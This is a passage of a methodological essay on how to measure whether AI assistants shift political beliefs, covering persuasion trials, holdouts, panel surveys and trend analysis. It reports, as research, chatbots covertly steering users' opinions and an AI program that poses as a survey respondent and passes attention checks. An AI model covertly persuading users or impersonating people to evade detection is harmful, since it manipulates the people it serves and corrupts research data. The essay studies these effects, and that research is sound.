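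Two explanations remain for the small covert effect. The policy may have come up rarely, or the covert arguments may have been weak when it did. If one covert exchange were as persuasive as the overt conversation and its effect lasted, only 9% of participants would need to have had one to produce an average effect of 0.034 SD. If only 40% of the effect remained at the final survey, 24% would need to have had one. In either case, the average would be small because few people encountered the argument. Kalla's conclusion would then hold well for a campaign about one policy, but less well for an assistant that leans the same way on hundreds of subjects, because most users would raise some of them.

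Timing may also account for part of the gap. The covert arguments could arise at any point in the eight weeks, so the effects of some had time to fade, while the overt conversation came at the end. If the survey followed that conversation closely, the 0.36 SD is mostly an immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of such an effect remained after a month, which would reduce 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD.

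Some effects fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats talk to a chatbot representing a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 SD compared with a control group, but a week later the difference was 0.05 SD and no longer significant. If the overt effect in Kalla's experiment faded at that rate, it would be about 0.04 SD after a week, almost the same as the covert one. This is only one possible outcome, since feelings about a party and views on a policy may well fade at different rates. A follow-up survey of all three groups would show how much of each effect remained.

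Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people spend using assistants. The covert effect would reach 0.22 SD in a year if it kept growing at the same rate, but would stay at 0.034 SD if it had already levelled off. The choice of policy also matters, because people hold some opinions more firmly than others. Participants who kept using their regular assistant alongside the custom-built one would have seen fewer of the arguments than if their regular assistant had made them.

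Other writers had reached a similar view before Kalla's results came out. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into meaningful real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, where he finds no evidence of it. Kalla's experiment supports that argument much more strongly than the lack of visible cases does, because ordinary polls would miss a half-point shift.

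### The arithmetic of a platform holdout

An AI company could run a much larger trial than any university. It could choose users at random, withhold its assistant or one feature from them for a year, and then survey both groups. It would need 39,200 answers from each group to detect a belief effect of one percentage point on an evenly split question, assuming full compliance and no baseline measures.

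Most people ignore survey invitations from companies. At a response rate of 2%, the company would need

$$\frac{39{,}200}{0.02}=1{,}960{,}000$$

invitations per group, or nearly four million in all. The largest assistants have enough users for that. OpenAI puts the number of people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week at about 230 million, a figure that Chen and colleagues cite. Fewer than 1% of them would fill a holdout of two million.

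The company would lose business from the holdout, so it might prefer a smaller holdout and a larger survey of other users. With a 10–90 split, it would need about 21,800 answers from the holdout and 196,000 from other users. It would then withhold the assistant from 1.1 million people instead of two million, but would have to send about seven million more invitations overall.

Response rates this low are dangerous if the assistant affects who replies, because uneven non-response biases the comparison just as uneven dropout does. To keep this bias below 0.1 percentage points on an evenly split question, the response rates of supporters and opponents who have the assistant must be within about one part in 250 of each other, for example 2.000% and 1.992%. Nobody can check this directly, because the company doesn't know the opinions of people who never reply.

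A safer plan is to survey people first and randomise only those who answer. The assistant then can't affect who enters the trial, and the company knows what the people who later drop out believed at the start. If the survey uses a single yes/no question, and first answers explain 20% of the variation in later ones, the trial needs about 31,400 final answers per group. If half the first-round respondents answer again, the trial must start with about 62,700 people per group, or about 6.3 million invitations in all at the same 2% response rate. The result also applies only to the sort of person who answers such surveys, because random assignment doesn't make the sample representative of the country.

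### Substitution, interference and shared shifts

People who lose access to one AI assistant can use another. If 60% of the holdout group switch to a rival that affects their beliefs in the same way, the difference in exposure between the groups is only 40% of what the company intended. A one-point effect then appears as 0.4 points, and the trial needs 6.25 times as many people to detect it, or 245,000 answers per group. At a 2% response rate, that requires about 24.5 million invitations across both groups.

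If people in the holdout group switch to other assistants, the company may still learn what its own product adds, but the experiment could miss the effect of AI on public opinion. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly tilted opinions in the same directions, so withholding one brand might change almost nothing even if assistants as a whole had moved the public by several points. Researchers can ask people in the holdout group which other assistants they used, but excluding those who switched would reintroduce selection bias.

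Interference also reduces the difference between the groups. If the assistant moves its users by one point, and what they pass on moves the holdout by 0.3 points in the same direction, the measured effect is only 0.7 points. A user who repeats the assistant's arguments too insistently might instead push friends in the holdout in the opposite direction, and the measured effect would then be too large.

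The hospital trial shows how to look for interference. Before assigning patients, Chen and colleagues randomly divided the doctors into two groups. Half the patients of the "exposed" doctors received the chatbot, and none of the patients of the "unexposed" doctors did. If seeing patients who had consulted the chatbot had changed doctors' habits, the exposed doctors' other patients would have been treated differently from the unexposed doctors' patients. They were not, and differences between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

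That null result comes from a setting with little exposure. Half the patients were offered the chatbot and 17% of those used it, so only about 8.5% of an exposed doctor's patients had consulted it. A doctor might well change her habits if half her patients had. Friends and relatives also talk about politics for years, whereas a doctor may see an outpatient only once.

Comparing the two groups can't reveal a *shared shift*, meaning a change that AI causes equally in both. Kalla's control group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. If that chatbot was slanted on the economic policy and the covertly persuasive version had the same underlying slant, the effect of that slant would cancel out in the comparison. The experiment estimates what covert persuasion added to chatbot use, not the effect of chatbot use compared with no use. Similarly, a company that compares its new model with its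 old one will find no difference if both move users two points to the left.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They were randomly assigned to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. The main finding was that participants' perceptions of the AI's competence and usefulness, and of their closeness to it, changed mainly with repeated exposure, whichever version they used.

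Because every group talked to a model, that conclusion rests on changes over time, not on random assignment. The conversations could have caused the changes, but so could answering the same questions day after day. A fourth group that answered the questions without talking to a model would have distinguished between these explanations. An outside trend is unlikely to explain changes over five days, but it would be a serious possibility in a year-long trial with the same design, and the researchers would again have to extrapolate from earlier polls.

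A holdout that starts now also misses any effect AI has already had on beliefs, because its members have had years to use assistants and to hear from people who use them. If AI moved opinion across the whole country by two points before the trial began, both groups start with that shift, and the trial can measure only what changes afterwards.

### Randomising whole towns

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning AI access to whole communities, because people talk mostly to others nearby. In the earlier example, half the public used AI and shifted by three points, while the other half shifted by one through ambient exposure. Comparing a town like that with a town that has no AI would recover the full population shift of two points. National news and contacts elsewhere would still reach both towns, so the comparison would miss any effect that travels by those routes.

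The cost is a much larger sample. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the thousandth interview in a town adds less information than an interview with someone from a new place. If *m* is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the *intra-town correlation*, the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns, the sample must grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. Detecting a one-point effect then requires about 862,000 people in 862 towns, instead of 78,400 people.

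| People surveyed per town | Multiplier | People needed | Towns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 862,000 | 862 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 156,000 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 85,500 | 8,550 |

Surveying fewer people in each town cuts the total but requires more towns. The trial would need at least 784 towns even with unlimited interviews, because towns would still differ. Using earlier polls of the same towns helps more. If they predict 80% of the variation between towns, the remaining correlation is about 0.002, the multiplier falls from 10.99 to about 3, and 235,000 people in 235 towns are enough.

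Keeping AI out of hundreds of towns for a year isn't realistic because anyone with a phone can reach an assistant. A company could more easily release a new model or feature in some places before others. This trial would still capture how the effects of the change spread through conversation, but it would again measure the difference between two versions, not the effect of AI as a whole.

### Consent and concealment

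Covert persuasion is hard to study with fully informed participants, because telling them what the chatbot is arguing makes the persuasion overt. Researchers can recruit people without telling them the study's exact purpose until the end, as is common in psychology. Akbulut and colleagues told all their participants afterwards, including those who had left early, which model they had used and why.

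In a field experiment on Reddit, researchers used covert AI accounts to try to change users' minds. They discontinued the experiment, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the accounts' persuasive tactics. Concealment made the setting realistic because users did not know they were being studied, but it also meant they could not consent or refuse.

Consent procedures can affect the estimate. People who agree to let a chatbot influence them may be more trusting than those who decline, so the result may not apply to the whole public. Akbulut and colleagues also let participants have their data deleted after learning what the study had done. In a trial of covert political persuasion, people who learned that a chatbot had been arguing against them might request deletion more often than the control group, which would bias the comparison as other kinds of dropout do.

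## Long panel surveys

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so researchers can compare their beliefs before and after they started using an AI assistant. A person's upbringing cannot explain a change in her answers if it affects both answers equally. A panel therefore avoids much of the bias that selection into AI use causes in a single survey. It also records the order of events. If a woman's support for nuclear power rose in 2024 and she first used a chatbot in 2025, her own use of AI did not cause the rise.

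Suppose researchers interview a panel twice, a year apart. Nobody uses AI at the first interview, and half the panel does by the second. The usual way to analyse such data is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in beliefs among people who did not adopt AI from the change among those who did.

| Support for nuclear power | First interview | Second interview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
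| Adopters | 58% | 62% | 4 points |
| Non-adopters | 52% | 55% | 3 points |
| Gap | 6 points | 7 points | 1 point |

Between the two interviews, users went from 58 to 62 and non-users from 52 to 55, so the estimated effect is (62 − 58) − (55 − 52), or one point. The second interview alone would show a seven-point gap between the groups, but six of those points were there before anyone had adopted AI.

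In symbols, the belief of person *i* at interview *t* is

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\tau A_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where α is everything fixed about the person, λ is whatever moves everyone's opinion at that time, *A* is 1 if she uses AI and 0 if not, τ is the effect of using it, and ε is random error. Subtracting her first answer from her second removes α. Subtracting the non-adopters' average change removes λ, which leaves τ and some error.

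A panel removes the bias from a fixed trait only if the trait's effect on the belief is also fixed. In the earlier example, users scored 0.2 SD higher on curiosity about technology, and each SD of curiosity shifted belief by 0.15 SD. The panel removes the resulting bias if that effect stays at 0.15. If news about data centres raises it to 0.20 between interviews, adopters gain an extra 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 SD, or half a point, that AI did not cause. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also subtracts any effect of ambient exposure on non-adopters from the estimate.

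### The noise in a change

If answers have variance σ² at each interview and correlate at ρ between interviews, the variance of the change is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_2-y_1)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Comparing changes in two equal groups takes 2(1 − ρ) times as many people as comparing final answers, where ρ is the correlation between a person's answers in the two interviews. The 2 is there because both interviews contribute random error, and the 1 − ρ because subtracting one answer from the other cancels the part of the person's opinion common to both. The first two correlations below come from the earlier calculations on reliability, and the effect is 0.02 SD of the recorded answers.

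| Measure of belief | Correlation between interviews | Multiplier | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question | 0.45 | 1.10 | 86,000 |
| Average of four questions | 0.72 | 0.56 | 44,000 |
| Very stable belief, measured very well | 0.90 | 0.20 | 16,000 |

When the correlation between a person's answers in two waves is below 0.5, taking the difference between them adds more noise than it removes. A researcher with a single yes/no question therefore needs a slightly larger sample to remove the influence of fixed traits.

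Extra interviews help because errors average out. With *k* interviews before adoption and *k* after, the variance of the change in a person's average answer is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*k*, so three interviews before and three after would reduce the required sample in the second row from 44,000 people to about 15,000. This is optimistic because it assumes that interviews years apart correlate as well as adjacent ones, that AI has its full effect by the first interview after adoption, and that the effect lasts.

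### When something else changes too

People often start using AI because their lives have changed. For example, a new employer provides a licence, a university course requires it, or someone moves abroad and needs a translator. These events can change beliefs by themselves. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) describes growing evidence from long-running panels that attitudes change after major life transitions.

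Suppose that 15% of adopters and 5% of non-adopters started a new job or course between interviews, and that starting one raises support for a policy by five points. Difference-in-differences would then show an effect of half a point even if AI had none. Researchers can ask about new jobs and adjust for them, but they are less likely to ask about a new friend or a growing interest in politics.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount. In the first example, the non-adopters' three-point rise is used to estimate how much adopters would have risen without AI. If adopters would have risen by four points anyway, because they were younger and read more about energy, the whole one-point estimate is bias. Nobody can observe how adopters would have changed without AI, so researchers usually check whether the two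 groups had similar trends before adoption and are somewhat reassured if they find no significant difference.

Researchers should often take less reassurance from finding no clear difference in trends between groups before treatment. *Pre-test with Caution*, by Roth, found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted this check, and could analyse 12 of them. For each, Roth calculated how steep a difference in trends the test would catch 80% of the time. The bias from a trend that steep was often about as large as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger. In the worst case, with a trend the test would catch only half the time, the 95% confidence interval missed the true effect 76% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

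Suppose a panel survey has three evenly spaced interviews, some people adopt AI between the second and third, and AI has no effect on their beliefs. If adopters are drifting steadily away from non-adopters, the gap grows as much between the first two interviews as between the last two, and the survey measures that growth equally well in both periods. So if a test for drift before adoption detects it half the time, the study will also report a false effect of AI half the time.

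With the four-question measure, a panel of 10,000 people, half of them adopters, has a minimum detectable effect of 0.042 SD, or 2.1 points on an evenly split question. If adopters' scores were already rising by one point per interview relative to non-adopters', the test of earlier trends would have only a 27% chance of detecting this trend. Nearly three-quarters of such studies would pass the test and then report, on average, a spurious effect of about one point.

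In fact, the average among studies that pass would be nearer 1.2 points. The calculations of the earlier drift and the later rise both use the second interview. Studies tend to pass when chance makes the gap at that interview look too small, which makes the earlier drift look flat and the later rise too steep. Roth proves that, when errors are similar across periods, passing the test always worsens the bias from a trend that runs steadily in one direction.

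He acknowledges that his sample contains only published papers, and that journals may prefer papers whose earlier trends look flat. He also considers mostly straight-line trends. A gap that widens faster each year would be harder to detect than a straight-line one, and a gap that levels off would be easier.

Roth recommends calculating the power of the test before relying on it, or replacing it with a sensitivity analysis. Suppose the panel of 10,000 gives an estimate of 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 4.0. The researchers can report that the interval would still exclude zero if adopters were gaining less than one point for other reasons. Readers familiar with energy politics can then judge whether the gain from other reasons was likely to be that small. If the estimate were one point, an interval of the same width would include zero even without any such gain.

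### Adoption dates and doses

Panel members start using AI in different years, and a simple regression may use early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. Suppose AI use shifts people's beliefs by one point in the first year and another point in the second. Between the second and third interviews, early adopters shift by their second point while late adopters shift by their first. The difference between the groups is zero, so this comparison shows no effect even though AI changed beliefs in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing new adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI.

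The amount of AI use relevant to a belief also varies among people who give the same survey answer about their use. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations with ChatGPT and other models and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of it was practical, such as a request to explain a ruling or draft a letter to an agency. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week has about 20 political ones a year across all political subjects. The true rate may differ because the conversations came from public datasets, not a random sample of users, but total use is still a poor measure of a person's exposure to AI output about any one policy.

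Political events also change how people talk about politics with AI. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans discussed politics with AI about as often as before, but voiced more opinions, with more emotion and more extreme positions. Conversations outside the United States did not change in this way. A panel survey with interviews before and after that election would be comparing two different kinds of AI use while the election result was also changing opinions.

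### How many people change their minds for good

Survey answers change a lot between interviews, but few of the changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years in overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014. Their method relies on the third interview. If people who change their answers have really changed their minds, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people merely wobble around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

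$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\phi\beta y_2+(1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

where β measures how predictable answers are overall and φ is the second interview's share of the prediction. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and values closer to 1 mean more lasting change. Most questions came out between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of lasting change.

One of the less settled questions was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been switching between answers at random, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as lasting changes. By the same method, the rate of lasting change was below 1% for most questions and no more than 5% for any.

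That estimate is probably too low by half. If *x* of the 257 people changed for good and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147. This makes *x* 37, or 1.6% of the sample, so lasting change is still rare.

On a yes/no question, a one-point effect on belief means that, on balance, one adopter in a hundred changes sides because of AI. Kiley and Vaisey found about that much lasting change on a typical question over two years, counting both directions and every cause. A ten-point effect would therefore be extraordinary, and a panel survey should be able to detect it. A one-point effect is plausible, but researchers would have to distinguish it from the changes among the 11% of people who change their answer anyway. If half of the panel's 2,259 people had been AI adopters, it could have detected a net difference of four points. Detecting a one-point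 difference would take about 36,000 people.

Some beliefs are less settled. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change in a period when leading politicians were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch also showed lasting change, mainly because the president changed. The method would miss a small influence that shifts everyone's beliefs the same way, because such a shift changes the intercept α but not φ. These results therefore do not rule out an effect of this kind from AI use among adults.

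### Leaving the panel and getting used to it

People drop out of panels. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with political chatbots, lost 18% of its participants between the first survey (1,983 people) and the second (1,627). The share who trusted AI was 69.6% at the start and 69.2% among those who stayed, so trust in AI had little to do with dropping out.

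A difference-in-differences estimate depends on who changed their views, so attrition can bias it even when the make-up of the panel looks stable. Suppose AI moves 2% of adopters towards a policy and 1% away from it, for a net effect of one point. If a quarter of the first group leaves and everyone else stays, the measured effect is half a point. The panel has lost only one adopter in 200, and its average age, education and trust in AI would look the same as before.

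Repeated interviews can change the answers of people who stay in a panel, which survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. Kiley and Vaisey describe two forms. Being asked about a subject may lead people to think and read about it and form a firmer view. People may also repeat an old answer after changing their minds, to seem consistent. If one in five people who change their minds does this, a one-point effect appears as 0.8 points. Not everyone who changes their mind can be doing this, since 11% of people changed their answer on abortion.

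Conditioning cancels out if it affects adopters and non-adopters equally, but it may affect them differently. A question about nuclear power might prompt an adopter to ask her chatbot about it, and the survey would then have caused some of the exposure it is meant to measure. Recruiting a fresh sample at each interview helps to detect conditioning, because new members have not answered the questions before.

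### Answers written by AI

A more recent danger is that AI writes some of the answers in online panels. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program answered consistently as a person with an invented age, income and party, kept track of its previous answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

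Those trials show that a program can do this, but they don't measure how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have confused people who get AI to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when given the link, and programs that remain undetected inside a managed panel. Remaining undetected in a panel is much harder, because panel companies track each member's identity, device and past answers. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, the paid-survey website.

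Prolific also paid for the largest count of suspected AI survey responses so far described in the press. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the trial covered only five AI systems, so it is weak evidence that the detector would catch one built to evade it, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a separate study of seven platforms, found large differences between them. Autonomous programs currently look like a small problem for a well-run panel, but the evidence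 comes largely from Prolific, which has an interest in the result.

People who use AI to help them answer are more common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory found signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, and cites an online task in which up to 24% of people used AI after being asked not to. These figures are for written answers. Ticking a box takes less effort, so people have less reason to use AI for it.

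Even a few respondents who let a chatbot answer for them could seriously bias a panel study of AI use, because only people who have adopted an assistant can do this. Suppose adopters are evenly divided on a policy, but 5% of them let a chatbot answer the second questionnaire, and it chooses the supportive option 80% of the time. Recorded support among adopters rises by 0.05 × (80 − 50) = 1.5 points, while the non-adopters' answers stay the same. A difference-in-differences analysis would then show a belief effect of 1.5 points even though nobody changed their mind. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* describes such data more generally as looking human but containing "model-shaped distortions."

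Researchers could interview a random subset of the panel in person and check whether adopters' beliefs change by the same amount in that group as in the rest of the panel. This would not settle every case, because someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a tax and then ticks the box herself may have been persuaded or may just want to finish the survey.

### When almost everyone uses AI

Difference-in-differences compares people who adopt AI during the panel with people who still haven't, and both groups are shrinking. In the 2025 survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. People who already use AI at the first interview contribute little, because nobody recorded their beliefs before they started. The table shows how this affects a panel of 10,000 with the four-question measure.

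| AI use at first and second interview | New adopters | Remaining non-users | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.1 points |
| 50% and 57% | 700 | 4,300 | 4.3 points |
| 90% and 93% | 300 | 700 | 7.2 points |

The people in the last row would also be unusual. Someone who doesn't use AI until nine in ten others have adopted it may distrust technology or lack a good internet connection, and her reaction to a chatbot may be weak evidence of how chatbots affected everyone else.

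Comparing people by whether they use AI for politics, rather than whether they use it at all, leaves a larger comparison group of non-users. In September 2025, 53% of US adults said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*. But many of them used AI for other things, and could still be exposed to a model's default slant that way.

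Researchers can instead compare people by how much their use increased, but this can mislead because people choose how much they use AI. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users were lonelier, but the kind of chatbot and conversation the researchers assigned had no main effect on outcomes such as loneliness. In a panel survey comparing heavy and light users, researchers would have found only the link between use and loneliness, and could easily have blamed the chatbot.

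Looking at changes in each person's use removes fixed differences between heavy and light users, but it makes errors in reported use much more damaging. If reports have reliability *r* and correlate at *c* between interviews, the reliability of the change is

$$\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If a measure of AI use has a reliability of 0.75, the figure Bartels found for television news, and a correlation of 0.6 between survey waves, the measured change in use has a reliability of only 0.375. A true effect of one point would then appear as less than 0.4 points. Comparisons by intensity of use are most useful when researchers ask about AI use on the specific topic and know why it increased, for example because an employer gave everyone access on the same day. These comparisons still miss any effect that light and heavy users share.

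### Panels of AI use and belief so far

There is little evidence from panels that follow both AI use and political beliefs. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times, but they studied the reverse question and found that political trust strongly predicts attitudes to AI. People with consistently higher trust, especially in the European Union, viewed AI more favourably. This is a difference between people, so a fixed trait such as general optimism could explain it, even in a three-wave panel. It also suggests that adopters and non-adopters may start with different levels of political trust, so researchers should measure trust before anyone adopts AI.

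The Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information* covers AI tools alongside older news sources, but it analyses only one survey wave, from October 2025. A proposal titled *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months and compare unrestricted use of a chatbot with use of one instructed to give balanced perspectives. Even if it split 900 people into two equal groups and measured their politics with four good questions, its minimum detectable effect would be about seven points.

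## Change-point detection in opinion trends

Pollsters have asked some questions for decades, so researchers can also look for AI's influence in the national trend. If AI changes beliefs, a long series of polls should show a *change-point* (a date at which its level or slope changes) when people start using AI, or when a company changes the model most of them use. Researchers don't need to know who uses AI, and because a national average includes everybody, it also reflects ambient exposure. But there is no comparison group, so researchers have to assume how opinion would have moved without AI.

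Some long-term trends in opinion come from generational turnover. If young adults replace 2% of the adult public each year, and they are 20 points more favourable to a policy than the people who died, support rises by 0.4 points a year even if nobody changes their mind. Over two years, that rise is larger than the half-point population shift estimated earlier. Generational trends are close to linear, so they are much easier to extrapolate than trends that speed up when a party changes its position or level off when most persuadable people have been persuaded.

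### When the date is known

*Segmented regression* fits one straight line to the polls before a chosen date and another to the polls after it. With *t* counting months, the model is

$$y_t=a+bt+cS_t+dR_t+e_t$$

where *S* is 0 before the date and 1 after it, *R* is the number of months since the date (0 before it), and *e* is error. The coefficient *b* is the existing trend, *c* is a sudden step and *d* is a change in slope.

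Suppose a pollster interviews a new sample of 1,000 people every month, for 24 months before an AI release and 24 months after. The question splits the public evenly, and sampling is the only source of error. Each poll has a standard error of 50/√1000, or 1.58 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated effect is 1.58/√*V*, where *V* measures the variation in the effect's pattern over time that the rest of the analyst's model does not explain.

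A step effect is 0 for the first 24 months and 1 for the next 24, so every month is half a unit from the average. If opinion was otherwise flat, *V* is 48 × 0.25 = 12. If the analyst must also estimate a trend, a straight line through the 48 months accounts for 75% of that variation, and *V* falls to 3. A gradual effect that is 0 for the first 24 months and then grows evenly to 1 over the next 24 has less variation, 5.25, because it is small for most of the period. A straight line accounts for 81% of it, leaving a *V* of about 1. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, as before.

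| Opinion without AI | Pattern of AI's effect | *V* | Minimum detectable effect | If the error is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Sudden step | 12 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Straight-line trend | Sudden step | 3 | 2.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Straight-line trend | Gradual bend, measured at month 24 | 1 | 4.4 points | 8.9 points |

The third row is the realistic case, since people have taken up AI over several years. A gradual effect that reached half a point by month 24 would have a 6% chance of producing a significant result, barely more than the 5% if AI had no effect. To detect it with 80% power, the pollster would have to interview 78,400 people every month.

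The effect of gradual AI adoption is hard to detect because it looks much like a trend. Suppose that without AI, support would have risen by three points in the first two years and by one point in the next two. Segmented regression would estimate an effect of minus two points, even though AI had played no part. If AI had gradually added two points in the second period, support would have risen by three points in both periods, and the regression would find almost no change in slope.

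A longer series helps if opinion would have followed a straight line without AI's effect. With ten years of monthly polls on each side of the date, the regression could detect a change in slope of 0.2 points a year, which adds up to two points by the end. But few contested opinions follow a straight line for twenty years.

### Errors that sampling does not explain

Real polls have larger errors than sampling theory predicts. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level elections with the results. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most reported margins of error implied. The last column of the table shows what happens if monthly opinion polls are equally inaccurate.

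Doubling is probably too pessimistic for a trend. Much of the error in election polls is bias shared by all the polls of one race, about two points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that bias that stays constant cancels out when a pollster tracks change. If the biases are normally distributed, they account for roughly half of the squared error. Removing them leaves a typical error of about 2.4 points, compared with the 2 points expected from sampling. The three minimum detectable effects would then be about 1.5, 3.1 and 5.3 points.

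But the bias may not stay constant. Supporters of a trailing candidate are less likely to answer polls, so bad news for one side can change the poll result without changing anyone's mind. The size of the error also depends on the kind of survey. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) reports Raphael Nishimura's objection that the factor of two doesn't generalise, because small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large samples of volunteers.

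*Autocorrelation* means that errors in neighbouring months resemble each other. A scandal that lowers support in March will still be lowering it in April. If real opinion wanders around its usual level with a standard deviation of one point, and 80% of any departure remains a month later, the minimum detectable step in an otherwise flat series rises from 1.3 points to 2.4. Larger samples can't remove this problem. Even with millions of respondents a month, comparing the averages before and after the date would have a minimum detectable effect of about 2.1 points. Modelling how departures fade would do somewhat better. An analyst who considered only sampling error would find a significant step in 30% of series where no step had occurred.

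### Searching for an unknown date

Analysts may not know when AI use should have started to affect opinion. An old method for estimating the date of a change, the cumulative sum (*CUSUM*), adds up how far each poll lies above or below the average of the whole series. If support jumps by two points halfway through 48 monthly polls, the early polls lie one point below the average and the later ones one point above it. The sum falls to about −24 at month 24 and then climbs back to zero, and its lowest point marks the likely date of the change. If support had stayed flat, sampling error would typically put the sum only about 5.5 from zero at month 24.

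The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a more general method for series with several changes. For every allowable set of change dates, it fits a separate regression to each period between them, then selects the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. Researchers use further tests to determine how many changes the data support.

Testing many months for a step raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests nearly every month in the 48-month series and applies the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors to the month with the strongest result, roughly 40% of flat series will appear to contain a step. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 2.9 standard errors. This raises the minimum detectable step in otherwise flat opinion from 1.3 points to about 1.7, and the pollster needs almost 80% more respondents to detect a 1.3-point step.

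Detecting a real change-point does not show what caused it, and AI companies release models so often that a release will often fall near the change by chance. If five companies each release two models a year on unrelated dates, 57% of months contain at least one release. If the estimated date could be a month off in either direction, the resulting three-month range has a 92% chance of containing a release. Researchers therefore need to name the release and the direction of the expected change before they look at the polls.

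### Building a comparison series

*Synthetic control* replaces the straight line with a weighted average of other series. For example, 60% of Spain's figure plus 40% of Portugal's might closely track Italian support for a policy over ten years. If an event then happens only in Italy, the later gap between actual Italian support and this weighted average estimates the event's effect. The method allows for a trend of any shape, provided the countries would have continued to share it without the event.

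To judge whether a gap is unusual, the analyst treats each comparison country in turn as if it were the affected one and measures the resulting gap. With 20 comparison countries, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The bigger obstacle is that ChatGPT reached Spain and Portugal on the same day as Italy, so if AI moved opinion equally in all three, there would be no gap. Comparing survey questions instead of countries has the same problem, since assistants answer questions about almost everything.

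### Other events around the same date

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the US midterm elections and nine months into a war in Ukraine that had raised energy prices in Europe. A change in opinion about energy or the US president that winter would have had several possible causes. Bartels described the same problem in earlier research on news, writing that in national time series it is usually impossible to separate the effects of the media from the effects of the events they report. Chatbots also pass on news, so a war may change opinion both directly and through chatbots' answers about it.

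Events can also change how people use AI, as the 2024 US presidential election did. To isolate that change, Zu compared conversations from shortly before and after news organisations called the race, instead of around election day, which people could anticipate. A narrow window excludes slow trends, but it can detect only effects that appear within days.

Changes in survey method create steps too. If a pollster moves from telephone to online interviews and this raises recorded support by 1.5 points, the step is large enough to detect in the flat series above. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found a similar problem in YouTube's transcripts, where the filler word "um" became unnaturally common around May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed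 all their recordings again with a single program. Pollsters can't go back and repeat their 2020 interviews with a new method. If respondents let chatbots answer online surveys, that also changes the method, and the change begins just when AI would start to affect beliefs.

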